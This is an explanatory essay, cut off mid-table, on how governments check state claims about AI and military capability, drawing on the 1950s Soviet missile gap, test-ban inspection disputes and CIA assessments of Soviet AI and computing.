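# Verifying state claims about AI capability in arms control and intelligence assessment

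## What it means to check a state's claim about AI

Governments make public claims about artificial intelligence (AI), as they long have about missiles and warships. A defence ministry announces a drone that finds its own targets, or a head of state promises that the country will lead the world in AI by a given year. Other governments have to decide how much to believe, because their budgets, export rules and war plans depend on the answer. Intelligence services do much of the checking, without the rival's consent, using satellite pictures, intercepted messages, informants and open publications. Where states have signed an arms control agreement, inspectors and officials also check whether each party keeps to it. Both groups developed their methods for bombers, missiles and nuclear tests, and only some of those methods work for AI.

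### Capability, intent and claim

A state's *capability* is what it can do now with its people, equipment and software. The naval strategist James Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, complains that Pentagon insiders use the word for hardware, although the Pentagon's own dictionary defines it as the ability to complete a task under specified conditions and to a specified level of performance. By that definition, an amphibious ship is hardware that contributes to the capability of landing troops on a foreign shore. An AI model is likewise at most an ingredient of a capability.

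*Intent* is what a state's leaders mean to do, as distinct from what they say or are able to do. It can be harder to know than capability, even with better spying. In the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability*, Sherman Kent separated facts that analysts know imperfectly from matters that nobody can know because the rival has not yet made up its mind. For example, analysts could in principle count the tanks in a depot, but the rival may not yet have decided whether to send them across a border next spring.

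A *capability claim* is a public or diplomatic statement that a state has a given ability, or will have it by some date. Claims about the future cause much of the trouble, because a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 is some evidence of what the state intends and where it may spend money, but almost no evidence of what works today.

In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer combined the two estimates in one line:

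Threat-Perception = Estimated Capability × Estimated Intent

Analysts already considered capability and intent together (a CIA estimate of November 1950 was titled *Soviet Capabilities and Intentions*), but Singer gave the pair the form that people remember, in which the two are multiplied. The perceived threat therefore falls to zero if either one does. Applying this to the Cold War, Greenhough writes in *The origin of threat assessment* that Singer hoped to reduce capability by moving weapons into United Nations custody, but that the Soviet Union fell and the intent disappeared before the capability did.

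Values near zero matter more in practice. If each term is scored from 0 to 1, an ally with a large nuclear arsenal might have a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.01, for a product of 0.009. If a coup raises intent to 0.1, the threat grows tenfold overnight, and satellite images show nothing new. A hostile state that makes threatening speeches but has no working weapon might have a capability of 0.05 and an intent of 0.9. The threat it poses grows only as fast as it can build weapons, which usually leaves traces. This is why military planners tend to watch capability even in countries they trust.

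The scores have no units and nobody can measure them, so the formula is more a reminder than a calculation. It also treats the two estimates as separate, while real assessors let one influence the other. Keren Yarhi-Milo, in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on how American officials read the Soviet Union and British officials read Nazi Germany. Political leaders relied on vivid impressions, such as those from personal meetings with the other side's leaders. Intelligence organisations inferred intent from the rival's weapons inventory, which they knew best. If an intelligence service does this, an exaggerated estimate of capability also raises its estimate of intent, so the error enters Singer's product twice.

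### Assessment and verification

An *intelligence assessment* is one state's own judgement about another. *Verification* is the narrower task of checking whether a party is keeping a rule it agreed to. The two can lead to different conclusions, because a state may build something alarming that no rule forbids, or break a treaty with a few old missiles that no other state fears.

Assessors and verifiers also differ in their access to information. An assessor works with whatever the intelligence service can collect, including through *national technical means*, the satellites, sensors and intercepts that monitor another country from outside its territory. A verifier may use all of that plus whatever the agreement provides, such as data exchanges and inspections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, negotiators designed the regime of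 the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms to build confidence in compliance and to provide transparency and cooperation. Some agreements provide much less. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists SALT I, SALT II and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as cases where states relied on their own intelligence collection to verify compliance.

The standard of proof depends on the purpose of the judgement. An assessor should give the reader a best estimate even when the evidence is thin. *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, tells American intelligence analysts not to avoid difficult judgements for fear of being wrong. A finding of non-compliance accuses a treaty partner, so it needs evidence that can withstand a challenge. But it cannot wait for total certainty, which Allan Krass called unobtainable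 in a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). He treated how much verification is enough as a political question.

The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* uses "monitoring" to mean gathering data and "verification" to mean judging compliance, which happens at the political level. The United States documents the two separately. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a president who submits a treaty to the Senate must include a verification assessment signed by the Secretary of State, and the intelligence community will probably supply its own monitoring assessment.

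Good monitoring cannot make up for a vague rule. Paula DeSutter (2009), who had run the State Department's verification bureau, wrote that intrusive inspection does little good if policymakers cannot decide whether an activity is permitted. She recalled the SS-23, a Soviet missile that a 1987 treaty banned. American officials found SS-23s in other countries, each with a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead, but there was still a dispute over who "possessed" them.

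### One claim, taken apart

Suppose a defence minister makes a familiar kind of claim, such as "Our swarm of 200 drones selects its own targets." That sentence contains at least four assertions, and evidence for one may be useless for checking another.

| Part of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| There are 200 drones | Satellite images of storage and launch sites; orders for enough motors and batteries | Imports of key parts that would cover only 40 |
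| They fly as a swarm | Radio traffic between the drones; the group closes up when one is lost | Every drone has its own pilot, or follows a path loaded before take-off |
| Software selects the targets | A captured drone with recognition software and a processor able to run it | Intercepts of operators choosing each target |
| The armed forces can use it | Ordinary units train with it and hold spare parts | Only the manufacturer's engineers ever fly it |

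Only the third row makes this a claim about AI. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, asks the same question in its work on verifying military machines, namely whether a system contains AI and, if so, which functions that AI could control. Software that steers a drone around trees is AI by most definitions, but it does not choose whom to attack.

Film of the event would be weaker evidence than the minister hopes. Commercial light shows fly hundreds of drones on preplanned paths, so a video of 200 drones in formation is relevant to the first row but barely to the others. Even strikes that continue after jamming has cut the radio link are ambiguous, because the drones may be picking targets or flying to coordinates an operator entered earlier.

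An assessor who gives each of the four parts of the sentence a 70% chance of being true, assuming the parts before it are true, should give the whole sentence about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but listeners tend to judge the sentence by its most believable part.

The same swarm could be at any of four stages. The state has *announced* it once the minister has spoken about it, and *demonstrated* it once the drones have performed in front of witnesses, usually on a day, at a site and against targets that the designers chose. The state has *fielded* the swarm once the army has issued it to ordinary units that can use it without the designers present. Fielding leaves routine evidence that is harder to fake, such as training courses, repair manuals and budget lines for replacement batteries. The state has *integrated* the swarm once commanders have built operations around it, so that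 artillery and electronic warfare units know what it will do and somebody has planned for the day it fails. A programme can stop at any of these stages for years, and the announcement alone doesn't show which one it has reached.

### Why states exaggerate and why they hide

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, gives the standard account of why governments mislead each other about strength. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two states that agree about their chances should be able to find a settlement both prefer to war. Fearon imagines two sides dividing $100, each of which would pay $20 to fight. If each has an even chance of winning everything, fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, and any split that gives both sides more than $30 is better than war. If each is sure of victory, fighting looks worth $80 to both, and no division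 of $100 can give both that much. Mistakes about capability can therefore cause wars that neither side would have chosen if it had known the facts.

The states' incentives get in the way of the obvious remedy, which is to tell each other the facts. Each also wants a good share of the $100, and looking stronger than it is may win a concession or deter a challenge. In Fearon's model, state B makes an announcement and state A then decides how much to take. If A took less whenever B sounded tough, B would sound tough whatever its real strength, and A would learn nothing from the announcement. When B loses nothing by making the announcement, A therefore makes the same demand whatever B says (leaving aside cases where A picks its demand at random). The result changes if making the statement imposes a burden or risk on B, for example because troops mobilise behind it, or if the two states deal with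 each other often enough for reputation to matter. The "missile gap", the American belief around 1960 in a Soviet lead in long-range missiles, came partly from boasts that carried no such burden or risk.

States also hide real strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more than Russia did about both armies, and Fearon argues that it might gladly have used this knowledge to win concessions over Korea and Manchuria without a war. But it had no way to do so, because the Russians had no reason to believe what Japan said about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely.

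Some weapons sharpen this dilemma because they work only while the other side doesn't know about them, yet they can't deter it unless it does. Green and Long (2017), in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, give the example of American tracking of Soviet missile submarines in the 1960s. Washington kept the tracking secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. A spy ring eventually revealed the secret, the Soviets did make them quieter, and the United States took years to recover part of its ability to track them.

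Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal?* that in a long peacetime rivalry, a state's choice to reveal or conceal a capability depends on how unique the capability is and how well the adversary could respond to it. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it and doubts that the rival can counter it. The Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence radio after the Soviets shot down a Korean airliner in 1983. The method of interception was ordinary, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to reform. By contrast, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had a programme called CANOPY WING for disrupting Soviet military command, and never hinted at it because the Soviets could have repaired the weakness fairly easily.

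A state can also reveal what a capability does while lying about how it works. Green and Long think the United States did this with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that stealth worked but feeding them false details about how. Partial disclosure can also waste a rival's money. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* describes states revealing just enough to provoke competitors into paying for defences against something they only partly understand.

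Many AI weapons look like the submarine case. If a rival knows which images fool a drone's target recognition, it can paint them on its trucks. So a state with a good system has some reason to stay silent about the details, while a state without one has no such details to protect.

### What a boast is worth

Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, puts a figure on this. It is simplest in odds:

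odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the state has the system, divided by its probability if the state does not. Suppose an assessor starts with a 20% probability that the swarm selects its own targets, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

The minister then boasts of having such a swarm. A state that has one might make this boast 90% of the time, and a state without one 75% of the time, since it wants the same respect. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.75 = 1.2. The odds become 0.25 × 1.2 = 0.30, so the probability rises from 20% to 0.30 / 1.30, or about 23%.

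Suppose the assessor has a crashed drone instead of a speech, with a suitable processor and recognition software on board. Suppose also that such a find is ten times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. The odds become 2.5 and the probability 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71%. The claim could still be false, because the wreck could be a prototype or the army could keep the software switched off.

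These likelihood ratios are invented, and analysts mainly disagree about which ones to use. But some conclusions hold for any reasonable choice. In Fearon's pure case, where making a claim has no consequences for the speaker and everyone has the same reason to make it, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 20%. Repeating a boast adds little. Five independent boasts with a ratio of 1.2 each would raise the estimate to 38%, but five officials reading from one script count as only one. Where secrecy is valuable, a boast can count against the claim. If owners of a working system would advertise it 30% of the time and bluffers 60%, the ratio is 0.5, and the boast should lower the estimate from 20% to 11%.

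### Saying how likely and how sure

An estimate of 23% or 71% has to reach a minister or a general in words, and words like "possible" mean different things to different readers. ODNI therefore fixes the vocabulary. American analysts must pick from one of two sets of terms, each tied to a range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
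| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

With only the minister's speech as evidence, an analyst rates the claim about the swarm "unlikely". The crashed drone raises that rating to "likely". The rating scale has no term for 0% or 100%.

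*Confidence* is how well supported a judgement is, as distinct from how likely the event is. It depends on how much source material there is, how good it is, and how well the analyst understands the subject. Two analysts may both estimate a likelihood of 71%, one from a single wreck and the other from a dozen wrecks, intercepts and a defector. The first should report much lower confidence, because one new fact could overturn the estimate. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. An analyst following this rule would write that the swarm probably selects its own targets, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because the judgement rests on one captured aircraft.

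The system's confidence levels work less well than its probability terms. ICD 203 did not define the levels, as the National Intelligence University (2024) points out, and agencies have used them inconsistently, so "moderate confidence" from two agencies may not mean the same thing.

### What is different about AI

The appearance of military hardware can be misleading. Holmes recalls the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships, with missiles and antennae crowded on their decks, looked more formidable than American ships that carried better missiles inside the hull. Observers could at least photograph those ships, but software has no visible form. Lamberth and Scharre write that a "smart" weapon may look much like a "dumb" one of the same kind, and an observer who can see a vehicle's sensors still cannot see the algorithm that uses them. An inspector with access to the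 code could see more, but the access needed to verify the claim may also expose the weapon's vulnerabilities.

A state could also load different software once the inspectors have gone, which takes far less time than building another missile. This weakens the old reason for watching capability, that it grows slowly and leaves traces. Once the drones exist, a software update may be enough to shift the choice of target from the operator to the software, so the capability could change almost as fast as intent.

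Private companies and research organisations develop most AI technology, and the same chips and image-recognition methods can serve a hospital or a missile. Finding them in a country is therefore about equally likely whether a particular military claim is true or false. AI also copies easily. Lamberth and Scharre note that openly available equivalents of the American text generator GPT-3 and image generator DALL·E appeared after 14 and 15 months, and that Meta's language model LLaMA leaked onto an internet forum. A state may therefore have an AI system that it did not develop, and counting copies, as analysts once counted bombers, is of little use when another copy costs almost nothing.

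Finally, AI systems often perform differently in the field than in tests. A recogniser that finds nearly every tank in its test pictures may miss many in snow, in smoke or under a new camouflage net, and its designers may learn this only when it happens. Secrecy makes this worse because, as Holmes warns, a weapon kept completely hidden is apt to underperform when its users never practise with it under realistic conditions. The minister who announces 200 untested self-targeting drones may therefore be sincerely mistaken about what they can do, whereas Fearon's account assumes that a state knows its own strength and chooses what to reveal.

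## Soviet missiles and nuclear tests: how boasts were checked, 1955 to 1963

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies did not know how many long-range missiles the Soviet Union had. President Eisenhower had proposed in July 1955 that each country let the other photograph it from the air, but Moscow rejected this "Open Skies" plan two weeks later, as CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts. The Americans therefore had to estimate the number of missiles without Soviet consent, and for several years their estimates were far too high.

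### A true claim and an inflated one

On 26 August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS announced the flight of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. American analysts could partly check the claim because they knew of a new test range, about 3,500 nautical miles long, from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan to the Kamchatka Peninsula, and had signs of launches on 21 August and 7 September. They accepted the claim in the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), a special estimate from that December. They wrote that Moscow might have timed the announcement for propaganda, but that its past statements of this kind had generally been based on real performance. The Joint Staff's deputy director for intelligence dissented because he suspected that both rockets were rehearsals for the Sputnik satellite launches in October and November.

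The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev went much further on 5 February 1959: "we have organized the mass production of intercontinental ballistic missiles". According to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, the agency accepted this as fact in its papers that year, although little new evidence had appeared. The true claim of 1957 probably made the later one easier to believe. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by Bird and Bird, lists both deceptive announcements and real success in testing among the causes of the missile gap. Clandestine sources later told the CIA that, according to Soviet missile officers, the government exaggerated each success to support a pretence that it had "hundreds" of ICBMs.

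### Counting what factories could build

US intelligence agencies set out their joint judgements in National Intelligence Estimates, where an agency that disagreed could add a footnote. In December 1957 the agencies had no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was preparing to produce ICBMs in large numbers, so they asked what Soviet industry could do if it tried.

*Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*, a 1957 CIA briefing paper, estimated how soon the Soviet Union could field a round number of missiles, 500 at 50 launch sites. Production would have to rise from six or seven missiles a month to about 40, which would take 10 to 14 months. Factories would have to make perhaps 700 missiles to deliver 500, because the rest would go to testing, training and reserves. The system would cost the equivalent of $2.2 billion to $3.5 billion, depending largely on how well the launch sites could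 withstand attack, and the Soviet economy could afford it. The analysts concluded that the Soviet Union would probably have its first ten missiles ready between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It could have 100 about a year after that, and 500 two or three years after the first ten. The analysts had previously expected the first ten only in 1960 or 1961.

The agencies repeated the figures of 100 and 500 ICBMs in August 1958, in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, which the State Department has since published. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen these numbers "arbitrarily" to measure Soviet capacity, and not as probable stockpiles. A reader who missed the footnote could easily expect the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs by 1961 or 1962.

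Factory output also shaped the estimate of February 1960, which projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961. Parkinson and Potter report that the low figure assumed one plant and the high figure two. The CIA's June 1961 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack*, includes a calculation that one large factory making 10 to 15 missiles a month at its peak would have produced 200 to 300 by the middle of that year. Subtracting missiles for tests, training and space launches left 125 to 200 for the armed forces. The analysts had not found the factory, but they thought it was probably in Kuybyshev and had narrowed the search to a few large plants.

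The method produced too high an estimate because it measured how many missiles the Soviet Union could build, rather than how many it had chosen to build and put on launchers. By 1961 the analysts recognised that missile production was not what limited deployment, since each launch complex took 18 to 24 months to prepare. The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was also poorly suited to deployment in large numbers because it weighed about 500,000 pounds, depended on railways and used a fuel that could not stay in its tanks for long. American analysts later concluded that in about 1958 Moscow had decided to deploy only a few and develop a smaller successor. At the time, they took continued SS-6 tests as a sign that many more were coming.

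There was still a serious argument for estimating the upper limit. In June 1961 the State Department's intelligence director objected that the estimate gave no figure for the largest force the Soviet Union could already have, which he put at 200 launchers. He thought 100 much more likely, but a president deciding how to protect American bombers needed to know what the evidence could not rule out. This is reasonable if readers distinguish what is possible from what is probable, but in Washington they often did not. In 1959 the defence secretary, Neil McElroy, testified that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. In January 1960 his successor said there was no gap, because the agencies now judged what the Soviets intended to do rather than what they could do. Senators accused the administration of changing the standard.

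### The evidence that did not turn up

By then some evidence pointed the other way. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been 15, and it concluded that the Soviet programme was proceeding at a deliberate pace.

Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile analysts, estimated from American experience that building launch sites for 500 missiles would take up to 500,000 construction workers, whose activity should leave traces. In 1960 an interagency working group examined about 95 suspected sites and could confirm only the test range at Tyuratam.

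The Air Force replied that American intelligence collection was missing the sites. It also believed that Moscow wanted "decisive military superiority", so it expected 880 missiles on launchers by mid-1964. Army intelligence took the opposite view in a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*. It argued that much of the evidence was negative, and that rejecting such evidence as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

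A rough calculation supports the Army. Suppose there were 12 launch complexes, scattered at random, and American intelligence had covered only a fifth of the likely territory. The chance of missing all of them would be 0.8 to the 12th power, or about 7%. The true chance was higher, because Soviet planners did not place sites at random and the Americans could miss a site even in an area they had covered. Even so, the Air Force should have lowered its estimate when the search found nothing, and it hardly did.

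### How the estimate came down

The U-2, an American spy plane that flew above most air defences, took the best photographs until 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. Its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was on his way to photograph two suspected missile complexes, Plesetsk and Yur'ya. After the flights ended, the US intelligence agencies could not settle their differences, and their August 1960 estimate contained 36 dissenting footnotes.

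In August 1960 Corona, the first American photographic satellite programme, returned usable film of the Soviet Union. Its pictures were much less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground, and a December mission photographed a missile site for the first time. In October an explosion at Tyuratam killed Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, the commander of the Soviet missile forces. Moscow Radio said he had died in an air crash, but American analysts noticed unusual flights into the test range and gradually worked out that a missile other than the SS-6, the SS-7, had blown up on its first test. If a replacement was so close, the Soviets had less reason to build hundreds of SS-6s.

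Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence, was passing documents to the CIA and the British. In a report of 16 May 1961, he called the missile gap a hoax and said the ICBM force was practically non-existent. His report alone was not enough to change the June estimate, which still gave 50 to 100 launchers. Satellite photographs from that summer then showed launch complexes under construction at Yur'ya and elsewhere. Their pads resembled a new pair at Tyuratam, which analysts now thought the Soviets had built for a smaller missile, so these complexes would probably have no missiles to fire until 1962. Analysts also used the photographs to rule out many suspected areas.

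In September 1961 the agencies estimated in *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* that the force had 10 to 25 launchers. By then they had good coverage of more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be.

| Date of estimate | CIA or majority, mid-1961 | Army and Navy, mid-1961 | Air Force, mid-1961 | CIA or majority, mid-1963 | Air Force, mid-1963 |
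|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 140 | 185 | 350–450 | 640 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | as majority | 50 | 75–125 | 250 |

The August 1960 figures for mid-1961 come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). Later analysis, cited by Parkinson and Potter, put the true number of launchers at 4 in mid-1961 and 91 in mid-1963. Even the September estimate was therefore too high for existing launchers, but its forecast was good. The agencies had reached that forecast by a different method, treating the eight launchers at Yur'ya as typical of a complex. For the high figure, they assumed eight complexes under construction and four about to start, which would add 12 × 8 = 96 launchers to 25 existing ones, for a total of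 121. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes in all, which would add 8 × 8 = 64 launchers to ten existing ones, for a total of 74.

### What the photographs left open

Launch sites were large, fixed and slow to build, so analysts could count them in overhead photographs. They identified about 50 sites along the western Soviet border, with some 200 pads for medium-range missiles aimed at Europe. The photographs did not show whether each site was fully operational or which type of missile it would use.

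Analysts judged the reliability of Soviet ICBMs using sensors that tracked test flights. From mid-1957 to mid-1960, about 80% performed properly once launched, but in the first four months of 1961 only six out of ten reached Kamchatka. Tracking revealed little about missiles that failed before launch, and the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, admitted to senators that he did not know how many there had been.

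Photographs could not show what Soviet leaders intended. In the fuller text of the September estimate, *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61, September 21* (1961), the Air Force still put the Soviet force at about 50 launchers, partly because it thought an aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial ICBM force. It was inferring weapons from intent, the reverse of what Yarhi-Milo found intelligence organisations doing. The majority thought there was a good chance that Soviet leaders had not yet decided how large a force they wanted by 1966. Later in the decade the agencies made the opposite mistake. According to the CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*, they failed to recognise in their projections how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match or exceed American missile deployments.

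### Three inspections or seven

Nuclear tests were a different problem from missiles because the United States wanted a treaty and could ask for access in return. The two sides observed a testing moratorium without inspections for nearly three years, from late 1958 until the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961.

Instruments outside the Soviet Union could detect explosions in the air or the ocean. Underground tests were harder to identify, because a distant seismometer could register an event without showing whether an explosion or an earthquake had caused it. Automatic stations on Soviet soil would help only if they were in the right places. Khrushchev offered three, but Kennedy objected in his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963) that they were all outside the most earthquake-prone regions. They would detect more events without identifying many more of them as earthquakes.

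Washington therefore wanted inspectors to visit some of the unidentified events. Its negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained the numbers in a February 1963 letter, published by the State Department as *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*. Soviet scientists estimated that their country had no more than 60 unidentified events a year, while American scientists thought there were many more. At one inspection for every five events, the United States would need 12 inspections for 60 events and 20 for 100. Better instruments let Dean lower the demand to between eight and ten in late 1962, and according to Time's *Test Ban Chronology*, it was down to seven in February 1963.

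The number of inspections the Soviet Union would accept had gone from three in 1960 to none in November 1961 and back to two or three. Khrushchev wrote that inspections were unnecessary and that he was accepting them only to reach an agreement. He also believed Dean had already offered to accept two to four, which Dean flatly denied.

A simple model shows how much the choice between three and seven inspections a year mattered. Suppose there are 60 unidentified events in a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors choose which to visit at random. Three inspections would reach the test 5% of the time, and seven about 12%. If the cheater needed five tests that year, the chance of visiting at least one would be 23% with three inspections and 47% with seven. Inspectors would do better if they chose the most suspicious events, and worse if they reached the right place but found nothing. Dean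 also pointed out that a country allowed three inspections a year would always keep some in reserve and might use only one.

### How much verification was enough

The dispute sharpened over a technique called *cavity decoupling*. An explosion packed tightly in rock crushes its surroundings and sends out a strong seismic wave. In a large enough underground cavity, the pressure spreads out before it reaches the walls, so the same explosion makes a much weaker signal, which distant stations may miss or mistake for a small earthquake. The physics was sound, but the technique's practical value to a cheat depended on uncertain assumptions about the geology, the digging, the containment of the blast and the other traces it would leave, as Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on limits for AI training runs. Opponents of a test ban chose the assumptions most favourable to the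 cheat, while supporters stressed the difficulty of the job and the consequences of getting caught.

Daley draws here on Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification. Gallagher argues that monitoring capability alone does not determine what counts as "adequate" verification. Technical evidence limits the plausible answers, because instruments have detection thresholds and evasion has costs, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

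The inspection numbers largely support this. Dean presented the American figure as scientific, and it did depend on the number of unidentified events. If one in five were inspected, 35 events would require seven inspections. But there was no seismological basis for choosing one in five, and in the model above the chance of catching a cheat rises steadily with each added inspection, with no threshold at which verification becomes adequate.

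Many American officials thought the remaining risk was worth worrying about. The US government held that the Soviets could conceal underground tests below five kilotons, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*. American analysts had linked Soviet tests in 1957 and 1958 to the lighter warheads that a smaller ICBM would need, so a country that tested in secret could keep improving its weapons while its rival observed a ban. Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, acknowledged in a discussion printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* that without atmospheric tests the United States could not offset everything the Soviets had gained from their latest series.

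Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, was more worried that the Soviets would spend several years under a treaty preparing another series of tests and then suddenly begin it. Preparations produce no seismic signal, so neither three nor seven inspections would have addressed this danger. The remedy would have been for the United States to keep its own test sites ready too.

The negotiators never agreed on how many on-site inspections to allow. American, British and Soviet officials met in Moscow in the summer of 1963, and their governments signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an archive of diplomats' recollections. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's tests with its own instruments. Both superpowers continued testing underground.

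## Soviet AI and computing as the CIA measured them, 1962 to 1991

American analysts could spot missile sites in photographs and detect underground explosions with seismometers, but their evidence of Soviet research on artificial intelligence was mainly papers and conference programmes. In June 1962 about 1,000 mathematicians, engineers, biologists and philosophers met in Moscow to discuss cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. They argued most about whether a machine can think. In September 1964 the CIA issued *Artificial-Intelligence Research in the USSR*, an early attempt by one government to assess another's progress in AI.

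### What the Soviet journals revealed

The analysts worked chiefly from open Soviet publications available by 1 May 1964. They listed about a hundred scientists with their institutes and subjects, and could follow some of the experiments in detail. At the Institute of Automation and Telemechanics in Moscow, for example, Mark Ayzerman taught a machine to recognise handwritten digits without telling it which features to look for. He treated each picture as a point in a many-dimensional space and hypothesised that pictures of the same digit lie close together. One of his methods gave each training example a "potential" that was strongest at the example's own point and faded with distance. The machine then assigned a new picture to the digit with the highest potential at the new picture's point.

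With ten training examples of each digit, Ayzerman's machine made no mistakes telling five digits apart and was right 85% of the time with all ten. The analysts noticed that its method closely resembled one in an American device about to enter service for identifying sonar contacts. The similarity was good evidence that Ayzerman's ideas were up to date, though he had chosen the test himself and the score depended heavily on how many digits he included.

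Analysts could learn little from the journals about work that the Soviets had not published. They knew of some self-teaching machines only from the titles of conference papers. The Soviet press printed a picture of a device that let blind people read ordinary type, but nobody had published how it worked. A reading machine in Kiev reportedly failed on only two of 35,000 typed numbers, but the CIA could not repeat the test.

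| Field | The CIA's finding in 1964 |
|---|---|
| Search, pattern recognition, machine learning | Compared favourably with American advances |
| Self-organising systems | Two to three years behind the United States in 1961 |
| Planning and induction | At a very early stage, with little progress in the West either |
| Brain modelling | Much emphasis, with physiologists working closely with mathematicians and engineers |

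Analysts arrived at the figure for self-organising systems by comparing the papers at a 1961 symposium in Kiev with those at a 1959 American conference. The topics and the level of achievement were similar, so the analysts took the Soviet lag to be roughly the time between the two meetings. The CIA later measured computers in much the same way.

There was no agreed standard for judging most AI research. The analysts warned that an American expert who found no Soviet work on his own approach would rate the Soviets lower, while American critics of that approach would credit the Soviets with avoiding a dead end. On problems that both countries were working on, the CIA judged the two about equal. It expected Soviet research to advance at least as fast as Western research, and thought significant theoretical achievements within five years "highly probable". It thought Soviet engineers would then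 probably be able to build the equipment.

The analysts were more cautious about the value of this work. They called AI a "far out" field whose potential could be "only dimly seen and not evaluated at present". They thought a centrally run state would gain a lot if AI greatly improved economic or strategic planning, but they did not estimate how likely that improvement was. They also took the unusual freedom of Soviet scientists to discuss thinking machines as a sign that the regime considered the research important. This is weak evidence, since officials may also allow a debate they think is harmless.

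The analysts' largest omission was conventional uses of digital computers, which they left out partly because they expected AI to depend increasingly on analogue machines or on hardware modelled on the brain. They therefore assessed Soviet AI without assessing Soviet computers, which turned out to be the weak point.

### Counting the computers

The CIA's *Foreign Computer Capabilities* reported that most Soviet computers had rather limited capability. Although there were relatively many of them, together they represented "only a modest total computing power". The best computers in Eastern Europe were imports from the West.

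The CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971) put Soviet output in 1970 at about 800 computers and American output at about 16,000. From 1955 to 1969, the Soviet Union made about 5,200 and the United States about 90,000. The CIA called the Soviet industry "troubled and lagging", and the models then in production used obsolescent transistors. This cast doubt on the 1964 judgement that Soviet engineers could probably build whatever the theorists designed, at least for anything the country needed in quantity.

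The Soviet Union needed many computers for economic planning, the use of AI that had most interested CIA analysts in 1964. Viktor Glushkov, a leading cyberneticist, headed a government council for bringing mathematical methods and computers into the economy. According to the CIA's *Enterprise-Level Computing in the Soviet Economy* (1987), the Soviets began a massive programme in 1966 to introduce computer-based management systems at every level of the economy. These ranged from simple automated bookkeeping to systems for moving economic data around the whole country, so a large number of installed systems was not necessarily evidence of much capability. The Soviet Union never built a national network that could run its economy. In the late 1980s, according to *Scientific Computing in the Soviet Union*, it was still creating a nationwide network for its Academy of Sciences.

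### Measuring the lag in years

By the 1980s the Soviets had copied so many American computers that the CIA could match products one to one. The Soviet mainframes followed IBM's System/360 and System/370, and several minicomputers followed models from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) closely enough to run its software unchanged. In the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), subtitled *Little Prospect for Catching Up*, analysts used these pairs to estimate the *capability lag*, the time between one country reaching a level of performance and another reaching it:

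lag = year of first Soviet delivery − year of first US delivery

The American processor AMD 2901 came out in 1975 and its Soviet copy, the K1804, in 1981, a lag of six years. The estimates covered civilian products, which the analysts considered indicative of military ones.

| Technology | Lag by first delivery | Effect of counting volume and quality |
|---|---|---|
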